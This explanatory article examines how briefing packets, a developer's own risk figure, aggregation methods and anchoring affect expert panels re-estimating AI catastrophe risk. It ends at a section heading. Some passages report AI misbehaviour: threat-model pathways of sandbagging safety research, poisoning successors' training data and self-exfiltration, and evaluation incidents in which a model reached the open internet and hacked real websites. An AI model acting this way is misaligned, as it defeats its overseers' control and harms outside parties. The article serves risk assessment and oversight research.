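# How briefing materials and a developer's own figures affect expert panels' estimates of AI risk

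## What does a panel receive when it re-estimates a developer's risk figure?

Companies that build advanced AI systems assess the risk that those systems will contribute to a catastrophe, and some publish the result. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, does so in periodic risk reports. Because a developer is judging its own product, it or a regulator may want a second opinion. Either can convene a panel of forecasters or subject experts, who each give their own probability for the same risk, model and period. The panel's number is the re-estimate. The developer's figure may be a probability, a range or only a verbal rating such as "very low".

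Panel members seldom have unrestricted access to the developer's systems. They work from a briefing packet, meaning everything they read or hear before they give a number, and much of it can come only from the developer. A re-estimate can therefore differ considerably from the developer's figure and still depend on information the developer supplied.

### Why ask for a number at all

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that regulators mostly have qualitative descriptions and a mix of competing methods to work with. Developers who sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act agree to estimate systemic risk with "state of the art" methods, but the drafters didn't define that phrase. California's SB 53 and the commitments developers made at the Seoul AI summit don't specify a method either.

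The US aviation regulator requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite this limit and complain that AI developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do but not for the risk itself. They add that errors in numerical forecasts are easier to see. If an analyst predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, the forecast is clearly wrong, whereas a forecast of a "significant" rise is hard to disprove.

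The comparison with aviation has limits. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can list most ways a system might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. A panel's probability for an AI catastrophe summarises judgment and is not based on a record of failures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that input from external evaluators contributes to the company's risk determinations and launch decisions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of its governance, may also request an external review of a risk report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

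### Who sits on a panel, and how it works

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel on AI, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), and draws on AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters earned the label by predicting unusually well in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and they have practice in telling a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Most of them have no special knowledge of how a laboratory monitors its models, so they probably rely more on the packet for technical matters than a domain expert would.

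Organisers often use a structured procedure to get numerical estimates from such a group. One widely used version is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the steps. The organisers recruit a diverse group. Each expert investigates the problem alone and submits a private, anonymous first estimate. The organisers pool these estimates and give each expert feedback, and a facilitator then leads a discussion. Afterwards every expert makes a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers aggregate the second round into the group's answer.

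*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* describes the protocol as a modified Delphi method. The Delphi method collects estimates over several rounds, with feedback between rounds. Murray and colleagues adopted the IDEA protocol for AI-enabled cyberattacks. They ask each expert for a most likely value and a confidence interval for each step of an attack, then combine the answers by simulation.

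In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups and had them estimate 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Two features of that study do not carry over to estimates of a developer's risk. The researchers could compare the estimates with what happened on the reef, but a panel on AI catastrophe has no such outcomes to check against. Reef experts can also look for survey data during the protocol's investigate step, while experts assessing an unreleased model have only the packet. Private first estimates keep panel members from influencing one another, but they do not correct an error in a document that all the members have read.

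### The parts of a packet

A full packet for a re-estimate would have eight parts, and their possible suppliers differ.

| Part | What it contains | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | The event, threshold of harm, model and period | Whoever convenes the panel |
| Threat model | The routes by which the model could cause the harm | Anyone, though the developer knows best where the model runs internally |
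| Capability results | Benchmark scores, expert trials, measures of research speed-up | Outsiders for released models; only the developer for unreleased models and internal measures |
| Safeguard tests | Attempts to get past filters, monitoring and access controls | Outsiders for what they can reach; only the developer for internal controls |
| Incident record | Past failures and near misses | Mostly only the developer |
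| Base rates | How often comparable harms have happened | Anyone |
| Developer's argument | The reasoning from the evidence to the rating | Only the developer |
| Developer's figure | The probability, range or verbal rating | Only the developer |

The wording of a question can affect a panel's estimate more than anything else in the packet. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Experts on the same panel gave a 2% probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, and 0.3% by 2030. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 participants, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within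 five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. The study gave more than a million deaths or a loss of over $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. The two panels had different members, but much of the gap between 0.3% and 10% must come from what each question counted as a catastrophe.

Several outside research groups have written threat models. Anthropic's own threat model for misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developer or a reasonable person would not accept) lists eight pathways. They include a model that holds back effort on safety research, one that plants flaws in the training data of its successors, and one that copies itself out of the company's control. A panel that receives only this list will tend to base its estimate on those eight pathways. Mowshowitz objects that the list is a poor sample of the dangers, because the company chose the eight items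 and then prepared a defence against each.

Anyone with an account can run a benchmark on a public model, but outsiders depend on the developer for results on an unreleased one. Anthropic's August report also covered "Model 2", an internal model that the company does not plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes scores of 62.8% for Model 2 and 50.3% for Mythos 5 on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers.

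A panel depends most on the developer for the record of incidents. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million of its contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of the gap because Anthropic disclosed it. Mowshowitz points to another disclosure, that a model had unintended access to the open internet on 141,006 occasions in the company's evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only when events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. Even the developer's record includes only what the developer has noticed, so a panel convened a few months earlier would have read a shorter list of incidents without anyone hiding anything.

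Base rates are public, but Murray and colleagues observe that there is little data on harm directly traceable to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the base rate. With so little historical data, a panel relies more on the rest of the packet, most of which comes from the developer.

A developer can also give reviewers material that it doesn't publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

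The developer's figure is the only part of the packet that the panel could work without. Organisers may still want to include it because it summarises the judgment of people who know the model well. But a stated number can pull later estimates towards itself more than the information it provides justifies, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

### What developers actually state

Anthropic rates risk in words rather than numbers. Its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) gave a rating of "very low, but not completely negligible". In an April 2026 update on its model Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The second Risk Report, a 186-page document published on 14 August 2026, raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company repeated the new rating in its September system card and attributed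 it to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

The other ratings in the August report have the same form. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts four threat models. The ratings for two of them, misalignment and help with already known chemical and biological weapons, worsened, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic revised its view of the weapons risk because of the classifier gap. It kept the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence, because the models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based tests.

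Behind the word for misalignment there is something close to a formula. As Mowshowitz sets it out, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations that nobody prevents. It then sorts misalignment into three kinds: known, unknown but pervasive, and unknown and confined to particular contexts. For each kind the contribution to risk is a product:

risk = (probability that it occurs) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (fraction of that harm left unmitigated)

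The formula has three factors for each of the three kinds, so filling it in would take nine numbers. Anthropic instead argues for verbal estimates, such as that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that mitigation of the resulting harm is "somewhat likely". Several of these claims depend on an earlier one, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic accepts that many of the others would fail if that one did. Together, the claims would put the risk from the eight pathways at "very low", but Anthropic settled on "low" to allow for the chance that its reasoning is wrong.

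A panel can't multiply "very unlikely" by "somewhat likely". It could estimate each of the nine factors separately, which would at least show where it disagrees with the developer, or it could estimate only the total, without showing which factors are in dispute. Either way, the organisers first have to turn the developer's quantity into a question. Anthropic rates an expected amount of harm, while a panel estimates the probability of a defined event by a certain date, so someone has to choose the event and the date.

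Verbal ratings are also easy to misstate. On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had given the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. Before the correction, a panel briefed from the summary would have started from a higher risk rating than one briefed from the full text. Ratings from different dates are hard to compare too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February called the corresponding threat model "sabotage" and began its argument from prior expectations about the models. By August the company had renamed the threat model and rebuilt the argument, so "very low" in February and "low" in August may not rate quite the same thing.

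No developer is known to have published a numeric probability of catastrophe for one of its own models, and no panel is known to have publicly re-estimated such a figure, though such cases may exist. Some of the nearest published examples are personal estimates. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, put it at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also called current risks low, which is compatible with his estimate because the estimate concerns future systems. Other examples come from panels such as LEAP, whose members estimate the risk from AI in general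 rather than from any one company's model. METR reviewed a developer's own assessment, but its role was to critique the argument and evidence.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

If "very low" and "low" stand for numbers at all, the numbers are small, and changes in small numbers are hard to judge in percentage points. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is only 0.09 percentage points, yet the risk has grown tenfold. A rise from 10% to 11% is more than ten times as large in percentage points but would change few people's minds.

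The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 10.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −1.996 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −3.000 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −4.000 |

On a base-10 log-odds scale, where even odds are zero, each tenfold change in a small probability is a shift of about 1. A panel that goes from 0.01% to 0.1% after reading an incident record has moved about as far as one that goes from 0.1% to 1%. The scale can also measure how differently people use a word. If one panel member takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 0.01%, they are about two units apart before either has looked at the evidence.

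How to combine the members' numbers is a separate choice. Suppose four of five members give 0.01% and the fifth gives 10%. The mean is about 2%, which is 200 times what most of the panel believes, and it would hardly change if the four had said 0.001%. The median, the middle answer when they are ranked, is 0.01%. Real panels can split this widely. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 forecasters and domain experts worked through their disagreement about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The midpoint is 10% if the two percentages are averaged directly and 1.7% if their log-odds are averaged.

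The median also has a drawback: it ignores how far dissenters are from the rest of the panel. If the one member at 10% has spotted a hole in the safeguard tests that the others missed, the median won't reflect it, yet that member's estimate matters to anyone weighing expected harm. Publishing the spread alongside the median partly fixes this. The Forecasting Research Institute does so for a newer kind of panel, made up of four AI models. Their median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe is 0.01% within twelve months and 6% by 2050, with the four estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

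## When is a panel right to change its number because of what it was shown?

Suppose a panel estimates a 1% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe within a year, then learns that the developer's estimate is 0.01%. The developer has seen test results and internal controls that the panel hasn't, so the panel would lose useful information if it ignored the developer's figure. But the developer also has an interest in the answer, and copying its figure would add nothing to what the developer already said. The right estimate usually lies between the two figures, and probability theory gives a rule for finding it.

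### The criterion

An item in the packet justifies a change in the panel's number only as far as the item would be more likely to appear in one state of the world than in another. With X for the catastrophe and E for the item, Bayes' theorem puts this as:

odds of X after seeing E = odds of X before × P(E | X) / P(E | not X)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio. On the base-10 log-odds scale, the panel adds the logarithm of this ratio to its estimate, so a ratio of 10 raises the estimate by one unit, a ratio of 1/10 lowers it by one, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

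Suppose the packet describes an incident in which the model got past an internal control. If the panel would expect such an incident in 40% of the cases where a catastrophe follows and in 10% of the cases where none does, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a panel that estimated the risk at 1% should raise its estimate to about 4%. Passing a safeguard test that nearly any model would pass has a ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change the panel's estimate, however thorough the write-up.

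This also separates learning from bias. An arbitrary number on the first page has a ratio of 1, so any shift it causes is bias. A developer's figure is harder to classify because it can inform and anchor the panel at the same time. The ratio also has to account for how an item was selected for the packet. If a developer runs ten tests and includes only the best result, the panel should consider how often the best of ten would look that good, which is far more often than a single test would.

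In practice, nobody can look these ratios up. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept Bayes' theorem as the standard but doubt that real people have the numbers it needs. For example, someone who has just met a professor from Helsinki has no prior opinion about what probabilities that professor is likely to state. A panel can still use the criterion to decide what to argue about, and experiments can test whether people change their estimates when the ratio is clearly 1.

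### What the developer's figure is worth

If we generously assume that the developer would certainly state 0.01% if no catastrophe were coming, then how much the panel should change its estimate depends on how often the developer would also state 0.01% if one were coming.

| How often the developer would state 0.01% with a catastrophe coming | Where a panel that began at 1% should end up |
|---|---|
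| Always | 1% |
| Half the time | 0.5% |
| A quarter of the time | 0.25% |
| One time in ten | 0.1% |
| One time in a hundred | 0.01% |

To justify copying the figure, the panel has to believe that the developer would miss or conceal the danger only about once in a hundred times. Missing it and concealing it affect the arithmetic in the same way, because a sincere developer with a blind spot produces the same reassuring number as a dishonest one. Anthropic discovered only in retrospect that its models had reached the open internet during evaluations, which suggests that blind spots are not rare. Ignoring the figure altogether also requires a strong belief, that the developer would have stated it whether or not the danger was real.

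Easwaran and colleagues offer a shortcut for people who can't estimate likelihoods. Their basic rule multiplies the two parties' odds. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) explains that this can make sense because, for opinions about objective chances, it in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. But applied naively to 1% and 0.01%, the rule gives about one in a million, far below either number. Both numbers are small largely because both parties already know that catastrophes are rare, and multiplying the odds counts that shared knowledge twice.

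The remedy in Easwaran and colleagues is a "break-even point", the reported number that would leave the listener's estimate unchanged. Their example is a basketball fan who is always too hopeful about the home team. If a listener sets the fan's break-even point at 60%, only a number above 60% should raise the listener's estimate of the team's chances. A panel can treat a developer the same way. If the panel thinks a developer in this position would state 0.01% by default, a stated 0.01% should not change the panel's estimate.

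Oddly, the rule can raise the panel's estimate even when the developer's figure is lower than the panel's own. If the same developer states 0.1% instead, that is a tenth of the panel's 1% but ten times what the panel expected to hear, so the rule takes the panel up to about 9%. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 could be an example. A reader who had expected the company to say "very low" whatever happened should have found "low" alarming.

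Easwaran and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which one person should defer fully to another. Two people pool what they know and agree on a probability. One then gathers more evidence while the other learns nothing. When the first returns with a new number, the second should adopt it, because the first has all of the second's evidence and more. A developer knows more than a panel about its own systems, but panel members may know things about other laboratories or past accidents that the developer's staff don't. The argument for deference also concerns what the other person actually believes, and a developer's published figure may differ from what it believes.

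Suppose the panel starts at −2.00 in log-odds, the developer's figure is −4.00, and the panel compromises by moving 0.3 of the way towards it. Psychologists call this share the weight of advice, and the next section gives measured values. The panel's estimate falls by 0.60 to −2.60, or about 0.25%, which matches the quarter-of-the-time row in the table. The corresponding break-even point is about 0.04%, the figure the panel would have expected from the developer if there were no news.

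A panel should give the developer's figure less weight if it has already read the developer's evidence, because the figure then adds only the developer's interpretation and anything the developer knows but left out of the packet. If the panel adjusts its estimate for the test results and then adjusts it again, by the full amount, for a figure the developer derived from those results, it counts the same evidence twice.

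### Counting the developer twice

A regulator now receives two estimates, 0.25% from the panel and 0.01% from the developer. It assumes they are independent and weights them equally. Averaging them in log-odds gives about 0.05%. If it had averaged the developer's figure with the panel's original 1% in the same way, it would have got 0.1%.

The developer's figure has a real weight of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, rather than the 0.5 the regulator thinks it gave, because that figure also accounts for 0.3 of the panel's number. Averaging the plain percentages has the same problem, giving 0.13% when using the panel's original estimate would have given 0.5%. The regulator can't correct the error from the two numbers alone, because a panel that reached 0.25% without seeing the developer's figure would have submitted the same number.

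*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example of why experts' probabilities alone aren't enough to determine the right pooled estimate. A coin has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each reports a probability of 2/3 that the next flip will be heads. If they saw different flips, someone who knew both results should say 3/4. If they saw the same flip, 2/3 is right. Forecasters often move a pooled estimate away from the middle to allow for separate evidence. This is called extremising, and it has improved forecasts in practice. The less the experts' information overlaps, the further it makes sense to move the estimate. Members of an AI risk panel who all read one packet are closer to the experts who saw the same flip, so if their pooled estimate is low, there is little reason to lower it further.

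Averaging a panel's estimates can give too much weight to what all the members know, relative to what each knows privately. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001) showed this mathematically for stock analysts' earnings forecasts in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) adds the qualification that an average can give shared information exactly the right weight and still give private information too little.

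Suppose the lone member who spotted a hole in the safeguards is this time on a panel of five, and the hole should raise the estimate by two units of log-odds. The average reflects the packet in full, because every member has taken it into account. But the hole raises the average by only 0.4, because only one of the five members has counted it. Averaging therefore underweights the evidence from outside the packet without overweighting the packet itself.

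Some aggregation methods allow for dependence between experts. Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, compared several on a large collection of past studies held at Delft University of Technology. Where the experts' judgements were correlated, the models that included the correlation made better forecasts. A regulator could use such a model, but it would need at least a rough estimate of the correlation, and a panel on AI catastrophe has no record of outcomes on which to base that estimate.

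### Why a large panel does not cancel an error in the packet

Mistakes that panel members make separately average out in a large panel, but mistakes they all take from the same briefing packet don't. If the packet overstates how reliably a monitoring system catches bad behaviour, everyone who believes it will underestimate the risk, and adding more members who believe it will only repeat the error.

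Let each member's error, measured in log-odds, have a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two members' errors. Averaging n members leaves an error variance of r + (1 − r)/n. The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays where it is. Dividing 1 by this variance gives the number of fully independent people who would do as well:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

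For 20 people with an error correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 20/6.7, or about 3. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* credits the formula to Clemen and Winkler's 1985 paper, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

| Error correlation | 5 members | 20 members | 100 members | No limit on size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
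| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.3 between experts is a reasonable assumption. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels, with 698 experts in all, who had estimated quantities from their own fields that researchers could later check. The mean correlation between experts was 0.39, based on where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty. Those experts could draw on their own data and reading, so the correlation may well be higher for a panel that depends on one developer's packet.

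Studies do find higher correlations when everyone works from the same information. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five facts, and their estimates had a mean correlation of 0.60. That figure can't go directly into the formula, because it concerns the estimates rather than the errors, and good forecasters agree partly because they are right. Broomell and Budescu's own model is more informative here, because it predicts that judges will agree more closely when the pieces of information they receive are correlated with each other. If the capability results, safeguard tests and incident record all come from one developer's staff, panel members may arrive at similar numbers even if they weigh this evidence quite differently.

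Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right. Cooke found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed, and advised looking for better experts rather than more of them. In the example with a correlation of 0.3, adding ten more members who read the packet would raise the panel's effective size only from 3.0 to 3.1. Adding one member with a separate source of information would probably help more.

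The formula also assumes that the shared error is equally likely to fall on either side, but a developer's packet seems more likely to understate the risk than overstate it. In that case the panel's average is predictably too low, and three independent people would do better than a panel with an effective size of three.

### When the argument behind a tiny number may be wrong

The developer's figure may come with an argument, and the panel may find nothing wrong with it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even then the panel shouldn't take a very small probability at face value. A report that gives the chance of catastrophe as one in a million has really given the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. What the panel wants is:

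P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the risk is one in a million if the argument is sound, but there is a 5% chance that it has a serious flaw, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 1 in 20,000. That is about 50 times the stated risk, and 98% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the one-in-a-million estimate would therefore barely change the total.

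Ord and colleagues wrote about particle accelerators, which critics feared might destroy the Earth through collisions. An influential analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put one such risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and if each had even a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%. The collider had run for five years before two other researchers noticed a gap in the reasoning. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The corrected risk was still tiny. The example shows only that expert reviewers can miss a real flaw in a high-stakes argument.

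Both the 5% chance of a flaw and the one-in-a-thousand risk given a flaw are guesses, and Ord and colleagues admit that the second is the hardest to estimate. They argue that crude values are enough to change the conclusion. If the chance of a flaw were 0.5% instead of 5%, the total would still be six times the stated risk. Anyone who uses one in a million unadjusted is also guessing, because they are assuming that flaws add no risk. Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they are wrong and reports should be taken literally, a stated risk of one in a billion would rise to about one in ten million.

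Doubt about a stated risk should raise the estimate when the stated risk is very low. If it is one in a million, for example, almost any other value is higher. Doubt does not always have this effect, and for a stated risk of 10% the correction hardly matters.

The reply establishes that the stated figure is too low, but not that 1 in 20,000 is right. If the developer's argument fails, a panel would presumably fall back on what it believed without the argument. For a panel that started at 1%, that gives a total of about 1 in 2,000. Safety engineers sometimes assume instead that failure is certain if the argument is wrong. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) show in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that someone with doubt x about a claimed failure probability y can't rule out an overall probability as high as x + y − xy. With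 5% doubt that is about 5%, however small the claimed number. They call this conservatism very unforgiving, and a panel needn't adopt it, but it gives an upper limit on the probability that the doubt could imply.

A developer may struggle to get the chance of a flaw well below 5%. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a small part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in that part, they would need to be 99.3% confident in each of its seven components. They expect this to be very hard, particularly where a component depends on a judgement about the future. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and that all of them must hold. An argument with several separate routes to the same conclusion could need less confidence in each component.

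Some developers already allow for error in their own reasoning. Anthropic's August rating was "low" rather than "very low" for that reason. A panel that applied its full correction for such error to the "low" rating would count part of it twice, so it should first find out what the rating already includes.

A second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. If each of two independent arguments has a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, and the total risk in the example falls from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 290,000. A panel that works through the developer's packet can catch an error in the developer's reasoning. But if the flaw is a false test result that both the developer and the panel rely on, the two arguments fail together and the risk stays at about 1 in 20,000.

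## How strongly does a stated figure pull an expert's estimate?

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe the classic demonstration of anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune to produce a number between 0 and 100. Each participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

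The wheel's number carried no information, so all of that movement was bias. A developer's figure usually justifies some movement, but it is hard to work out how much.

### Three explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as adjustment that stops too soon. People start from the anchor, move towards values they find believable, and stop when they reach the near edge of the believable range. Suppose a panel member would accept anything from 0.03% to 3%. This person would stop near 0.03% if they started from 0.01%, and near 3% if they started from 10%. The less someone knows, the wider the range is and the further apart the two stopping points are.

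Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, points out that this explanation doesn't account for anchors that are already believable. People have no reason to adjust away from these anchors, yet the anchors still pull their estimates. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* also reports no evidence that people adjust in only one direction from an anchor.

The second explanation is selective recall. To check whether the anchor could be right, people look for facts that would support it, and those facts are still in mind when they give their own number. A panel may think first of the monitoring and access controls if it reads "0.01%", but of the incidents if it reads "10%".

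The third is distortion of the response scale. On this view, the anchor changes how people turn a belief into a number but not the belief itself, so 1,000 pounds sounds like a lot after they have thought about 20 pounds. Frederick and Mochon (2012) found that people gave a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just estimated a raccoon's weight, but their estimates of the giraffe's height did not change.

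Researchers haven't settled which explanation is right. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, think that selective recall and scale distortion may each account for part of the effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, got results that fit adjustment better than selective recall. If anchors only distort the scale, panel members who saw a low figure could still rank this risk correctly against others, and only their percentages would be off. If anchors change what people recall, their reasoning is one-sided too.

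### Two ways to measure the pull

The anchoring index is the gap between the median estimates of two groups that saw different anchors, divided by the gap between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the medians are as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

For small probabilities it makes more sense to calculate the index from logarithms. Suppose two panels read packets that differ only in the developer's figure, which is 0.01% in one and 1% in the other. The panels' median re-estimates are 0.1% and 0.4%, respectively. In log10 units the anchors are −4 and −2 and the medians are about −3.0 and −2.4, so the index is 0.6/2, or 0.3. Log-odds give the same answer to two decimal places, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small.

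The measured pull of a stated figure can depend heavily on the scale used. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) asked administrative law judges to compensate a worker whose supervisor had racially abused her and then fired her. All the judges read that she had seen a similar plaintiff win compensation on a television court show, but only half were told the amount, $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without the amount and $50,000 with it. That increase is 11% of the way from $6,250 to $415,300 in dollars, but 50% of the way in logarithms. The logarithmic figure describes the effect better because the median award was eight times as large.

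Weight of advice follows one person instead of comparing two groups. The person makes a private estimate, sees someone else's figure and then estimates again:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (other's figure − first estimate)

*Paying due heed to others' opinions* (Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio, 2019) cites an average weight of advice of about 0.3 from earlier research, the same value as in the previous section's example. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that the weight depended on how good the adviser sounded. The last column of this table applies the meta-analysis's averages to a panel member who starts at 1% and then sees a developer's figure of 0.01%, assuming that people move the same share of the distance on a log scale.

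| Description of the adviser | Average weight of advice | Member's second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests low quality | 0.32 | 0.23% |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.18% |
| Suggests high quality | 0.48 | 0.11% |

By the previous section's reasoning, a fall to 0.11% is justified if the developer would state 0.01% only about one time in nine when a catastrophe was coming, and a fall to 0.23% if it would do so slightly less than one time in four. Neither belief is absurd, so a weight in this range doesn't prove a panel is biased. But the range is narrow, and people moved almost a third of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality.

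The same average weight can also produce different panel medians. If every member moves 0.37 of the way toward the developer's figure, the median falls from 1% to 0.18%. If 37% of the members adopt the developer's figure and the rest ignore it, the median stays at 1%. Both patterns are realistic. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) gave 475 German law students a manslaughter file with sentencing demands from the prosecution and the defence. Both demands affected the students' sentences, and the results best fitted the explanation that each demand had influenced different students.

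### Estate agents, judges and auditors

Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested whether training protects experts from the influence of a stated figure. They had students and estate agents tour a house and appraise it, and showed different people different list prices. Both groups' valuations followed the list price. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* later found an anchoring index of 0.67 among estate agents, nearly twice that of the wheel of fortune. A list price resembles a developer's figure in that the person who sets it knows the property well and gains if others believe it. It is also normally some evidence of what a house is worth, so agents have some reason to consider it.

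A stated figure can influence experts even when they are told it is random. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, a file on a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The participants read that the prosecutor wanted either three or nine months on probation, and were told that this number was random. They said whether the demand was too low, too high or just right, and then passed sentence. Those who saw nine months gave longer sentences than those who saw three.

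To remove any doubt that the number was random, the researchers had another group, made up of junior lawyers, produce the sentencing demand by rolling dice loaded to give three or nine. Although 79% of the lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision, the higher roll still led to longer sentences. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effects at 0.71 standard deviations for the experiment with judges and prosecutors and 0.80 for the one with dice. The samples were small, at 39 and 52 people.

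The source of a demand didn't seem to matter much either. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered one of 12 months, an anchoring index of about 0.36. The experiments in that series were also small, with 19, 44 and 16 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

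According to Englich, experienced judges were as biased by anchors as junior lawyers but felt much more certain about their sentences. If the same applies to AI risk, giving more weight to confident panel members would not correct for anchoring.

An auditor's work is the closest to a panel's. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the managers of an American public company assess its internal financial controls, and for larger companies an outside auditor then makes a separate assessment. Earley, Hoffman and Joe (2008), in *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments*, call management the "first mover" and the auditor the "second mover". They argue that a second mover is vulnerable to the "curse of knowledge", an inability to ignore information one has already processed. Like an AI developer, management has an interest in the result and supplies much of the evidence. The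 auditor often has to disregard a conclusion rather than a number, so the problem could also arise when a developer publishes only a verbal rating.

### Where the effect shrinks or disappears

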